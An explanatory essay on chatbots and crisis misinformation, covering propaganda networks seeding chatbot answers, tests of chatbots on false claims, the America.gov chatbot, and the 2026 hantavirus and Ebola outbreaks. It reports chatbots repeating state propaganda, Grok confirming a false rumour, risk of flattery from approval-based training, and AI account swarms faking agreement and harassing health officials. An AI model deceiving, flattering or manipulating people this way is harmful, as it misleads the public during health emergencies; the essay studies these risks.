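A chatbot draws on the text in its training data and, increasingly, on web pages it finds when someone asks a question. Governments can try to influence both by publishing large amounts of propaganda. Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, few of which attracted many human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time.

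Another team, led by Maxim Alyukov, found much less Russian disinformation. The chatbots it tested repeated such claims in about 5% of answers and cited Pravda sites in about 8%, mostly on questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The team concluded that the problem was a shortage of good information on those subjects rather than successful manipulation.

NewsGuard's later work also suggests that chatbots' answers depend on what is available online. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, July 2026) reported a test of 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favoured China. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. They repeated claims about Taiwan more often (35%) than claims about the West (20%), probably because few international outlets cover Taiwanese local news. When asked whether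 millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, the French company Mistral's chatbot said in English that there was no credible evidence of this, but in Mandarin it said yes and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

The gap was not universal, as ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin. With only ten claims, a few odd answers can change a chatbot's score substantially. ChatGPT still did best overall, giving false information 13% of the time, compared with 40% for China's DeepSeek.

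A test that NewsGuard helped with the same month had more favourable results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the American broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true. Six chatbots correctly rebutted the stories about three-quarters of the time. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

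The two tests had similar results despite their different headlines. The chatbots Lin and Blachez tested repeated false claims in about a quarter of their English answers, and those NPR tested failed to rebut false claims clearly in about a quarter of cases. The headlines differ mainly because NPR also tested ordinary search engines, which failed to challenge the false stories more often than the chatbots did, even though a search engine needed only one relevant and accurate link on the first page to pass.

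The AI summaries above search results did worse than both chatbots and ordinary links. Google's summaries rebutted most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to rebut most of them. Many people see these summaries without choosing to consult AI. Some chatbots also raised doubts only late in their answers. When asked about a false story that a French magazine had supposedly published, Meta AI described it as a real report and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

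Both tests covered international politics, so their percentages should not be applied to health. Established medical questions are covered by decades of reliable pages, which a new disease lacks. In April 2026 *Nature* reported that scientists had invented a disease and that chatbots had told people it was real. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give more false information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and others also found that models give much better answers once fact-checking articles are in their training data. Fact-checkers' work is therefore now useful for training AI models, even though Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States.

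### A chatbot that uses only official sources

One remedy is to restrict a chatbot to approved sources. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that promises answers "only from official government sources". Its developers had help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026).

The US government's new AI chatbot began by contradicting the president on subjects such as the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. Within hours it stopped answering some political questions. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got answers and others got refusals. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) notes that it still rebutted some of Trump's other claims. Whoever changed it, this shows that an operator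 can quickly alter what a chatbot tells its users. A health agency could correct a dangerous error the same way in an afternoon.

For health information, the chatbot cites agencies that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. runs. The epidemiologist Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*) and found that it got some right and some wrong. On the day of the launch, Kennedy said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". For example, he said, AI might contradict an official who claimed that a vaccine would prevent infection and transmission. Officials did make roughly that claim about COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, but a chatbot that can use only government sources is poorly placed to contradict the government.

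A chatbot that relies on public health agencies can be no more reliable than they are. A perfectly accurate summary of the CDC's reworded page on vaccines and autism would give a parent a false impression, and checking the summary against the page would reveal no mistake. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC.

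DeVerna and colleagues recommend a different restriction, that chatbots answer health questions only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. In the United States in 2026, this would probably give better answers on vaccines than relying on the CDC. It would also mean taking a side in a political dispute, and people who distrust the societies might move to a chatbot that uses sources they prefer. Facebook faced much the same problem when it relied on health agencies to decide which claims were false.

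A poor chatbot can damage the organisation that offers it. Harrison (2026) searched for published accounts of how public health professionals in rich countries use AI outside outbreaks. He found only eight among 5,400 records, and three of those were about chatbots. One of the three described a chatbot that did not work and might have undermined trust in its developer.

### Harm without a public record

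DeVerna and colleagues begin with the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic, and went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about the chatbot only days later, when he was well enough to tell them. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what advice he had received.

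When a doctor gives bad advice, there is usually a medical record, and when a drug harms someone, a doctor can file a report that regulators will count. A chatbot's answer is normally visible only to the user and the company. The user may not realise it was wrong, and someone who was falsely reassured may never connect a late diagnosis with the conversation. DeVerna and colleagues argue that this invisibility is itself a major risk, because nobody outside the company can detect a pattern.

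Allen, Watts and Rand could estimate how much Facebook links reduced vaccination because everyone who saw a link saw roughly the same headline, and Facebook had counted the views. A chatbot gives each person a different answer, so even if researchers knew exactly how many conversations had taken place, they would need to read many of them to know what people had been told.

In an August 2026 survey, 48% of American physicians called social media the biggest driver of medical misinformation and only 3% named AI chatbots, according to TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026). They may be right, since many more of them have years of experience with patients who bring in claims from social media. But doctors hear about a chatbot only if the patient mentions it, so their opinions may be a poor guide to how much misinformation comes from chatbots.

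Still, researchers can study some real chatbot conversations, and the two analyses of ChatGPT use in poorer countries did so. Such collections are small, and people who let researchers read their chats may differ from those who don't. The collections also become available too late to be useful during an outbreak.

DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to their own health conversations, companies to report harmful exchanges as drug makers report side effects, and independent researchers to have continuing access. That access could expose sensitive information. Zaman and Hoque judged that 3.6% of the conversations they studied posed high or extreme privacy risks, for example by naming a stigmatised illness alongside details that could identify the person. A reporting system could avoid most of this risk by collecting selected exchanges without names, but companies would then decide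 which ones to select.

### Whether this would work in a fast crisis

Nearly all the successful trials dealt with settled questions. Doctors have used the HPV vaccine since 2006, for example, and the evidence that it prevents cancer is strong. In March 2020 the most urgent questions were whether to wear a mask and whether the virus spread through the air, and the official answers to both were wrong or incomplete. A chatbot restricted to official sources would have repeated those answers to everyone who asked. One that weighed all the published evidence might have been right about masks sooner, but it might also have given too much weight to the early, weak studies of hydroxychloroquine.

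Reliable information is also scarcest at the start of an outbreak, when rumours are plentiful. A chatbot that searches the web can find guidance published that morning, but only if an agency has published some. The benefit that Wack found from fact-checks in training data would come too late, because companies do not retrain their models every day. Agencies that want chatbots to give good answers in the first week would have to quickly publish clear pages, in many languages, that say what they don't yet know.

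Politics would make persuasion harder. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues chose the HPV vaccine partly because it divides Americans less than the COVID-19 vaccines do. In the research review *Vaccine communication*, Nan (2026) argues that even credible experts with well-designed messages may persuade few people once vaccination has become a matter of political identity. Costello's conspiracy experiment gives some reason for hope, because many of its participants held politically charged beliefs. In the cancer screening trial, the chatbot also worked better among people with low trust in the CDC, the people whom agencies failed to reach in 2021. That result came from an exploratory analysis, in which researchers test many subgroups and some differences appear by chance.

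In one respect, the trials may understate what chatbots could do. The researchers assigned parents a subject, whereas someone in an outbreak would ask about their own fever or their own child, and would probably listen more closely. Timing would matter, as it did for the adverts of 2020 and 2021. A chatbot would be most useful in the first weeks, before people had made up their minds, provided it had reliable information by then.

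A chatbot could also be more candid than officials were. Petersen's experiments suggest that this would build people's trust but make them somewhat less willing to act. A chatbot can explain at length why experts are unsure, which is difficult at a press conference. No trial has yet tested whether people follow a chatbot's advice when it tells them that the advice may change, or how they react when the advice does change.

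For now, chatbots seem likely to help most with questions that have known answers, such as where to get a test or whether a vaccine is safe with a particular medicine. During COVID-19, WHO used simpler chatbots to answer some questions of this kind. The disputes that most divided people over the CDC, about masks, schools and how far vaccines stop transmission, involved changing evidence or partly political choices. On those, a chatbot would have had the same poor sources as everyone else, and a few companies' products would have passed on the same mistakes to hundreds of millions of people.

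## The hantavirus and Ebola outbreaks of 2026

In May 2026 two outbreaks made news within two weeks of each other. They were the first large tests of how information spreads in a crisis since generative AI became common. A hantavirus infected 13 people linked to a cruise ship, and false claims about it drew millions of views. An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had killed more than 6,000 people by December, and some rumours about it led to violence.

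### Old claims about a new outbreak

People usually catch hantaviruses from rodents. The Andes virus, a strain found in Argentina and Chile, can also pass between people, though usually only through prolonged close contact. It broke out on the MV Hondius, which had left Argentina on 1 April with almost 150 people on board. WHO learned of the outbreak on 2 May and rated the risk to the public as low. By the time WHO declared the outbreak over on 2 July, 13 people had caught the virus and three had died, according to B.T.'s *WHO erklærer udbrud af hantavirus fra krydstogtskib overstået* (2026).

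Most of the false claims came from the COVID-19 pandemic. On 6 May a Texas doctor who had promoted ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, against COVID-19 wrote that it "should work" against hantavirus too. According to KFF's *Hantavirus Outbreak Revives COVID-Era False Health Claims*, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former member of Congress, shared the post, and the next day the doctor offered to sell the drug without a prescription to her own followers in Texas. The doctor theorized that ivermectin would work because it stops viruses from multiplying in the cell nucleus, but hantaviruses multiply outside it. Other people claimed that COVID-19 vaccines caused hantavirus, because Pfizer had listed it among the conditions to watch for during its vaccine trials.

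A third claim was that someone had planned the outbreak. People cited as evidence that Moderna had been working on a hantavirus vaccine since at least 2024. *Staged claims and Israeli hoaxes* (Nilsson-Julien and Paternoster, 2026) reports that one post hinting at this had more than 4 million views on X. KFF thought this claim less widespread than the others, but fact-checkers in Europe ranked the staged outbreak among the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU that month. Neither judgement is based on a full count of views.

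Science Feedback's *Hantavirus outbreak reignites COVID misinformation tropes* concludes that the immediate harm from the misinformation was probably small, since the virus was never likely to cause a pandemic. The greater concern, according to the article, is that many of the accounts spreading it had built large audiences during COVID-19 and could reach them again immediately in a worse emergency.

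Russian state media used the outbreak against Ukraine. According to UNN's *Russian propagandists spread fake news about a "hantavirus outbreak" among AFU servicemen*, TASS and RIA Novosti cited an anonymous source in the Russian security forces to report a mass outbreak of hantavirus among Ukrainian troops. Other outlets added that Ukrainian commanders had forbidden treatment, according to Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda invents fake hantavirus 'outbreak' among Ukrainian soldiers*. UNN and Ukrinform are Ukrainian news agencies and not neutral, but the Russian reports offered no evidence. Detector Media (2026), a Ukrainian media watchdog, described the story as a real medical issue inflated into a catastrophe. Like the KGB's story about AIDS, it depended on an anonymous source and a frightening disease, and it could have been written without AI.

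### What the fakes were made from

Experts told the New York Times that AI had made it easier to spread false messages about the hantavirus outbreak, according to extracts in HIFA's *The Hantavirus Outbreak Is Resurrecting Covid-Era Misinformation Tactics* (2026). Alethea, a company that tracks disinformation, found a TikTok video with an AI-generated world map showing dozens of outbreak clusters when there were fewer than ten cases. People also passed off AI-generated images of the events as real, according to *Hantavirus-related disinformation, a new menace for bodies and minds?* (2026) from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network that includes fact-checkers.

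Several popular fakes used real material. On 7 May a Threads post showed a clip of a WHO briefing with a false caption saying that WHO had confirmed 149 new cases. The post drew 70,000 reactions and more than 32,000 shares. Thai PBS Verify's *Distorted WHO briefing falsely claims 149 Hantavirus infections* (2026) explains that the clip came from a genuine briefing and that two AI detectors found no sign of AI in it. In the briefing, Tedros had reported eight cases and said that more were possible.

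The post about Moderna used a screenshot of a real article. People also shared a map as proof of rapid spread in Europe, but its creator had intended it to track news coverage, according to Euronews' *Viral hantavirus map does not show confirmed cases* (2026). Some users called Jake Rosmarin, a travel influencer who had been on the ship, a "crisis actor", but PolitiFact found that the video they shared of him was real. AI would have saved little work on any of these posts, since a false caption takes seconds to write.

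EDMO's *Hantavirus Disinformation Rekindles COVID and Vaccines Conspiracy Theories* (2026) gives the best available figure for AI's share of disinformation. In May, 32 European fact-checking organisations published 1,558 articles, of which 175 (11%) dealt with content created or altered using AI, down three percentage points from April. The figure covers all subjects, including Ukraine and immigration, so the share for hantavirus could be quite different. It also counts articles rather than views, and fact-checkers are more likely to notice an AI-made picture than a post that a chatbot wrote.

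### Asking a chatbot to confirm a rumour

AI also made one rumour look better supported than it was. Users on X asked its chatbot, Grok, what "hanta" meant in Hebrew, and some of these posts had millions of views. Grok answered that it meant a scam or a lie, which suited both people who thought the virus was a hoax and people who blamed Israel for it. Hebrew has no word "hanta", and hantaviruses take their name from a South Korean river, the Hantan.

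*Hantavirus Hebrew origin story is a viral fraud* (Summers, 2026) found that AI search tools appeared to have repeated the claim from social media. Users then posted screenshots of the answers as proof. A rumour repeated by a chatbot could therefore look as though an independent source had checked it. Grok later gave a corrected answer, but there is no record of how many people who saw the first answer also saw the correction.

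Hardly anyone had a reason to write about the Hebrew meaning of "hanta" before May 2026, so the tools could probably find little besides the rumour itself. ChatGPT gave a better answer when Neil Pakenham-Walsh, coordinator of the health information network HIFA, asked whether the outbreak was a hoax to influence American elections. It said there was no credible evidence of this. He thinks people will increasingly use AI to question what they hear. One good answer and one bad one are too few to show which use is more common.

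### Ebola without a vaccine

On 5 May WHO learned of an illness that was killing many people in Mongbwalu, in Ituri province in eastern Congo. Ten days later a laboratory identified it as Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare species with no licensed vaccine or treatment. WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, when there were eight confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones.

By 26 August WHO had counted 5,794 confirmed cases and 2,786 deaths. By 2 December there were 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). That is nearly three times as many deaths as in the region's 2018–2020 epidemic.

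### The "Ebola business"

WHO's African office publishes bulletins on what people are saying and asking about outbreaks. *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 1–15 May 2026* (2026) records an early suspicion that someone was exaggerating the epidemic to attract money. *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 16–31 May 2026* (2026) reports that this "Ebola business" narrative had become highly visible in Congo and had appeared in Kenya and Nigeria. Congolese people also objected to safe burials, in which trained teams prevent mourners from touching the body. In Kenya, people argued about isolation centres and an alleged agreement with the United States, and the debate soon shifted from health to sovereignty.

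Insecurity Insight, a Swiss-based group that monitors threats to aid workers, tried to measure such talk. Its *Ebola Business* (2026) examined 819 public posts from the first days and found no harmful information in them. Of 1,246 comments, however, about 35% contained a harmful or misleading narrative, including 12% that denied the epidemic and 15% that expressed hatred of ethnic groups, mostly Rwandans and Tutsi. The analysis found no sign of a coordinated campaign.

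When the group later recounted these comments by keyword search, the harmful share was about 6%. Insecurity Insight's *What Evidence That These Statistics Are Not Lies?* (2026) uses the keyword method for all six rounds. The last column below is the harmful share multiplied by the number of comments.

| Period in 2026 | Comments analysed | Harmful share, by keyword | Harmful comments, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
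| 14–18 May | 1,246 | 6% | 75 |
| 18–24 May | 1,724 | 3% | 50 |
| 25 May–1 June | 3,890 | 4% | 155 |
| 2–8 June | 3,235 | 3% | 95 |
| 9–15 June | 3,282 | 5% | 165 |
| 16–22 June | 4,382 | 2% | 90 |

Keywords miss sarcasm and hints, so the group treats these shares as minimums. The share also depends on what else people are discussing. In the last round it fell to 2%, largely because an opposition politician's remark about the football World Cup drew 1,160 comments, hardly any of them about Ebola. More than half of that week's posts came from Kinshasa, the capital, across the country from the epidemic, and 89% were in French, so the figures are a poor guide to opinion in the mining towns and villages where the virus was spreading. One commenter wrote that many people in the affected area had trouble using social media and could hear radio news for only a few minutes at a time.

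The comments classed as harmful also mix false claims with complaints that may be justified. On 15 June a health organisation warned of dangerous gaps in the response, and the government called such criticism alarmist. Commenters overwhelmingly sided with the organisation, accusing officials of embezzlement and saying that health workers had gone unpaid for five or six months. Someone who thinks officials are stealing Ebola money may still believe the disease is real and cooperate with doctors. Officials would have to pay the workers to answer the complaint about wages, whereas they can rebut the claim that Ebola is invented.

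### Attacks on health workers

In June a crowd in Bunia, the capital of Ituri, attacked a Red Cross team that was burying an Ebola victim. People punched Daniel Uyirwoth Welo, a 27-year-old volunteer, and hit him with shovels and machetes. *As mentiras que alimentam ataques contra profissionais de saúde* (Silva and Mwai, 2026) reports that a rumour that the coffin was empty had spread locally and online. Some in the crowd said Ebola did not exist, and others thought the team had come only to raise money. BBC journalists identified 12 cases in which communities resisted Ebola measures, and verified seven with social media footage.

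Misinformation was clearly involved in Bunia, but the motives for other attacks are often less clear. Insecurity Insight lists six attacks between 15 and 20 June, including the destruction of a treatment centre and the brief kidnapping of five response workers by armed groups. It gives the attackers' reasons for only one, in the city of Beni, where residents accused two workers disinfecting a dead person's home of inventing the disease for profit. Armed groups in the region also attack clinics for reasons other than misinformation.

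In *Ebola Outbreak* (allAfrica, 2026), Sriram Shamasunder rejects misinformation as the main explanation. He argues that colonial governments prevented disease mainly to keep people fit for extracting resources, and that responders who merely correct false beliefs ignore this history. But history and misinformation can both contribute. A long history of exploitation may explain why people in Bunia were ready to believe that the coffin was empty, while the rumour explains why they attacked that burial on that day.

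### Answers on the radio

Congolese authorities launched an online campaign against mistrust in June, but much of the response was on the radio. In Bunia, the journalist Vérité Johnson started a programme on Radio Télévision Mont Bleu to combat rumours, and it won over some residents, according to *As Ebola spreads in Congo* (Kabumba and Adetayo, 2026).

Insecurity Insight also examined 508 clips that six stations broadcast in the week to 22 June. False claims appeared only when presenters, doctors, clergy or survivors repeated them to correct them. Since May, the focus of the programmes had shifted from the belief that Ebola was witchcraft or a curse to claims that people had made the virus or that organisations had invented the epidemic for money.

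The clips show what people could hear, but not whether they believed it. Unlike the programmes, the online comments were mostly about corruption and politics. Officials had said there was no treatment, then announced that patients had recovered, and commenters asked what the patients had recovered with. That question needed a better answer, which is that fluids and other supportive care help some patients survive while their bodies fight the virus. Insecurity Insight recommends explaining this repeatedly and letting survivors tell their own stories where they are willing.

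### How much distrust can explain

Health workers list everyone an Ebola patient may have infected and check on them for 21 days. WHO's target is to reach 95% of these contacts, but in the eight weeks to early December teams reached 79% to 84%, with the worst results in North Kivu province. WHO's reasons include insecurity, lack of money and transport, poor phone coverage, people moving around, fear, and displacement. It does not say how much each contributes.

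Distrust could explain the whole shortfall only under extreme assumptions. Up to a third of the population denied that Ebola existed, according to *In DRC, fighting Ebola means fighting misinformation* (McKinnon, 2026). Suppose that a third of contacts were deniers and that teams reached 95% of everyone else. The teams would have had to reach only 47% to 62% of the deniers to produce the actual results. That is possible, but it would mean that the fighting, the roads and the phone network did not reduce the share of contacts reached at all. Some of the fear that WHO mentions is also a reasonable response to armed men. Distrust therefore probably explains part of the 11 to 16 missing points, but not most of them unless deniers were very hard to reach.

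The follow-up rate may also miss the worst effects of distrust, because it covers only contacts whom health workers know about. A family that hides a sick relative never appears on the list, so it does not lower the rate. A better measure is the share of new patients who were already on a contact list when they fell ill.

The lack of a vaccine is a more likely reason why this epidemic outgrew the last one. Distrust was also high in 2018, but health workers had a vaccine to offer. Without one, control depends on people reporting symptoms, naming their contacts and accepting safe burials (Ramalingam, Moran et al., 2026, *Putting Communities and Trust at the Centre of Outbreak Control*). The same distrust may therefore do more damage now. But the epidemics differ in other ways too. This time the virus spread unnoticed for weeks, and PolitiFact (2026) has examined whether American aid cuts weakened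 the response.

### AI's part and the missing figures

There is little evidence that AI-made content affected the Ebola epidemic. One widely shared video, in which a woman claiming to be in Congo said "There is no Ebola here", had more than 41,000 likes on X, according to AFP's *'No Ebola here'* (2026). Anyone with a phone could make such a video without AI. The disinformation researcher Christopher Nehring told DW that the rumours about invented diseases, hidden cures and laboratory viruses are decades old.

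However, the monitoring could easily have missed AI-generated content. Insecurity Insight sorted comments by what they claimed, not by how they were made, and it could not trace the origin of one video that people shared as footage of an attack. It thinks such footage often circulates in private WhatsApp groups before reaching X, where researchers can see it.

To judge AI's part in either outbreak, researchers would need to know how many people saw each false item. Platforms can count these views but seldom publish the figures. Researchers would also need to survey people in the affected areas repeatedly about what they have heard, whether they believe it and whether they have cooperated with health workers. AI's benefits are just as hard to judge. Some people in Ituri may have asked a chatbot how Ebola spreads and received a good answer in Swahili or Lingala, but only the companies that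 run the chatbots could say how many.

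## What the precedent implies for more capable AI

The outbreaks of 2026 gave little evidence about whether AI does more harm or good in a crisis. People who expect serious harm therefore rely heavily on COVID-19 as a precedent. Their argument has four premises:

1. During the pandemic, an information technology (social media) weakened a risk institution, meaning a body whose job is to detect, warn of or manage a danger, such as a public health agency.
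2. This made the response to the pandemic materially worse.
3. More capable AI shares the features of social media that did the damage, or has them in a stronger form.
4. The response to other catastrophes also depends on institutions that people will listen to.

If all four are true, AI makes other catastrophes more dangerous, including ones it has no part in causing. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls something with this effect a risk factor. Risk factors, such as war between great powers, increase existential risk, which is the risk that humanity's long-term potential is destroyed. Ord measures a factor by comparing the total risk today with what it would be if the factor were as small as possible. He calls a condition that lowers the total risk a security factor. AI could have both effects, so the argument also depends on AI harming crisis institutions more than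 it helps them.

Seger, Avin and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, published in October 2020, before any vaccine was available. They use "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the processes that give it reliable information, and argue that democracies need it to act together in a crisis. In workshops, they worked through hypothetical crises to see what could go wrong, a method that is good at finding weak points but can't show how much damage each one does. The threats they list include competition for attention at the expense of truth, insular communities that reject any challenge to their views, and technologies that make it harder to judge a source. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from CSER, the Cambridge research centre that led the work, says that false claims about cures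 and face coverings had already made it harder to coordinate the public response to COVID-19.

### How well COVID-19 supports the argument

The claim that social media weakened health agencies is the least certain part of the argument. The steepest falls in trust in the CDC came among Republicans in 2020, as Trump turned against the agency, and among Democrats after Kennedy took charge of it. Trust held steady in between, even as Twitter dropped its rules on COVID-19 misinformation. Refusal and rumour had also disrupted vaccination campaigns for more than a century before social media existed.

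The evidence better supports the weaker claim that platforms spread politicians' attacks on the agencies and kept reports of the agencies' real mistakes circulating. If so, anyone using the precedent should ask how politicians and movements that want to discredit an agency will use AI, as well as how AI will affect individual readers.

Vaccine refusal clearly caused many deaths, but social media platforms were probably responsible for only a small share of them. If Facebook links prevented 3 million vaccinations, they may have led to about 12,000 deaths, or roughly 1% of the American COVID-19 death toll. That is a terrible number of deaths, but it explains little of why the American response went badly.

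Even if the precedent is weak, the conclusion may still be true, because AI could damage institutions in ways that social media never did. The evidence for it would then have to come from studying AI.

### When a few points of coverage matter

How much harm a small fall in vaccination does depends on the disease. Suppose that each case infects 3 other people when nobody is immune, and that a vaccine blocks 90% of transmission. If a share c of the population is vaccinated, each case infects on average

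R = 3(1 − 0.9c)

other people. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, and the threshold is a coverage of about 74%. The figures are illustrative and do not describe a real disease. The table shows what happens if false claims reduce coverage by 6 percentage points.

| Coverage without the false claims | R | Coverage with them | R | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.44 | 89% | 0.60 | Shrinks either way |
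| 75% | 0.98 | 69% | 1.14 | Shrinks without them, grows with them |
| 50% | 1.65 | 44% | 1.81 | Grows either way, but faster with them |

If 1,000 people are infected at the start, the tenth round of infection would produce about 780 new cases at 75% coverage and about 3,600 at 69%. A shift of a few points in coverage determines whether an outbreak grows only when coverage is already near the threshold. The Facebook estimate of lost vaccinations, about 1.3% of users, would raise R by only about 0.04.

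During COVID-19, most of the harm from vaccine refusal probably came from people going without protection themselves, which happens at any level of coverage. The vaccines blocked far less than 90% of transmission once the Delta and Omicron variants were spreading. If a vaccine blocked only half of transmission, R in this example would be 1.5 even if everyone took it, so no level of coverage could stop the outbreak.

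Measles is different because it is so contagious that stopping it requires vaccination coverage of about 95%, and American kindergartners are already below that. A change of a point or two in coverage matters much more for measles, especially because unvaccinated children tend to live near one another.

AI could also raise vaccination coverage above the threshold at which an outbreak starts to shrink, for example if a chatbot increased it from 69% to 75%. In the most successful chatbot trial so far, for the HPV vaccine in China, the gain was about 5 points, but most of that was people who had booked a vaccination rather than received one.

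### What AI has in common with social media

Social media and AI both make content cheap to produce and quick to spread, let people target particular audiences, and are under private control. But these similarities matter to the argument only if the shared features caused the harm during COVID-19.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False claims were already free and plentiful before generative AI, yet most people saw few of them, and a small group of very active users saw most. Readers' attention is also limited, so if AI produced a million more false articles, most would go unread. They calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content before the balance favored misinformation.

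The Facebook data support Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about supply, since a single *Chicago Tribune* article got more views than all the flagged links combined. But misinformation can do harm without outcompeting reliable news, because losing a few points of vaccination coverage near a threshold is enough. They also say their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies and the effects could be worse elsewhere. Skilled propaganda writers may have been scarce in some languages. Fazze, the marketing agency that attacked Western vaccines, put Portuguese hashtags on Hindi memes, a mistake AI would easily have prevented.

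Targeting is less powerful than people often assume. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that tailoring AI messages to the individual made them about 3 percentage points more persuasive in some studies and had little or no effect in others. Campaigns must also get their messages in front of people, which often costs more than writing them.

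How fast false claims spread matters less than it seems, because vaccine refusal often builds slowly, as it did with MMR in England. AI could help health agencies more than their opponents, since the agencies have usually been slower.

The clearest similarity between social media and AI is that private companies control both. Facebook decided on its own to ban the claim that the virus was man-made, and later to allow it again. An AI company has more power because it shapes the answers as well as deciding who sees what.

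### Persuasion in the laboratory and outside it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people who discussed trivia questions with AI changed their beliefs about the answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for those who discussed them with other people. In another, AI-written propaganda shifted opinions by 21 points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.8 points more persuasive. Experiments have also found that training a model directly on whether it convinced the user can make it more persuasive.

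The report found little systematic evidence that, outside the laboratory, AI manipulation is widespread or works better than what people write. Only about 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. European fact-checkers reported 11% for May 2026, but as a share of their articles rather than of flagged content.

Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI did not have the large effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections, which should have been a good opportunity for AI persuasion. Politicians who were willing to lie mattered much more. Candidates and their backers spent more than $15 billion on American elections that year, but Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections.

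Voters usually know the parties well, while people facing a new disease may have no opinion about it yet, so evidence from elections may understate AI's influence in the first weeks of an outbreak. Simon and Altay's argument also gives reason to doubt that AI could repair crisis information by persuading people. They point out that campaigns for healthier habits do much less than making those habits cheaper or easier. If AI can't easily dissuade people from getting vaccinated, it may also have trouble convincing those who are reluctant.

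### AI accounts that imitate a crowd

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a way AI could overcome the problem of reaching people. A swarm is a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. One person could run thousands of such accounts, which could join online communities, make friends and wait.

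The 22 authors include David Rand, who worked on the Facebook estimate, and Filippo Menczer, who worked on the study of anti-vaccine tweets. They accept that Russia's 2016 campaign had no detectable effect on opinions, and attribute this partly to the limits of human staff. Faking agreement may do more damage than any single argument. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 5% chance that a vaccine is dangerous, then reads stories of injury from five parents who seem unconnected. If each story is twice as likely to appear when the vaccine is dangerous as when it is safe, five independent stories should raise the parent's estimate to about 63%. If one operator wrote all five and would have done so whether or not the vaccine was dangerous, the estimate should stay at 5%.

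Few people reason this exactly, and many discount stories from strangers. But health agencies already struggle to counter personal stories, and until now a person had to find or invent each one. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms could harass people until they withdraw from public life. Health officials would be obvious targets, since many received threats during COVID-19.

They present these harms as conditional and note trends that might limit them, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on established news outlets. No one has shown that a swarm changed the course of a crisis. Accounts run by AI still compete for the same limited attention, and people who start to suspect that strangers online are fake may stop believing them. That would weaken the swarm, but it would also hurt real patients who report a real side effect. An agency monitoring vaccine safety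 could then miss an early warning like the first reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome in 1976.

### What AI does differently

The largest difference between AI and social media is that people can converse with AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote mainly about content that people come across. They set aside the mistakes chatbots make when answering well-meaning users, and called it speculative that chatbots would build relationships with people to mislead them. Asking chatbots about health has since become common. Their argument is still strong for social media feeds, but it applies much less to conversations.

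A chatbot can address the specific worry that keeps a parent from vaccinating a child, and experiments on conspiracy beliefs suggest this can work. But it can also agree with the worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on users' approval may reward models for flattering people or telling them what they want to hear. The report also says that people find AI more persuasive after longer and more personal conversations. If a chatbot makes a false claim in a private conversation, no other users can see it and object, as they can on a public feed.

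Chatbots also draw their answers from sources, which helps on settled questions such as childhood vaccines. Early in an outbreak, however, good sources are scarce and whoever publishes first has more influence. Propaganda networks such as Pravda could exploit this.

A few companies set the rules for what chatbots tell hundreds of millions of people. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a new drug, its maker can correct it everywhere within hours, whereas the false posts of 2020 existed in millions of copies. But an error can spread just as widely as a correction. Suppose someone consults five sources, each of which has a 10% chance of being wrong about a question. The chance that most of them are wrong is under 1% if the sources are independent, but 10% if all five rely on the same page.

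Someone could also take control of the source. When Kennedy's appointees changed the CDC's advice, parents could turn to paediatricians and state health departments. If most people relied on one or two chatbots, or on a single official one such as America.gov, they would have fewer alternatives. Taking over a source does more damage when it has been reliable, because people have stopped checking it.

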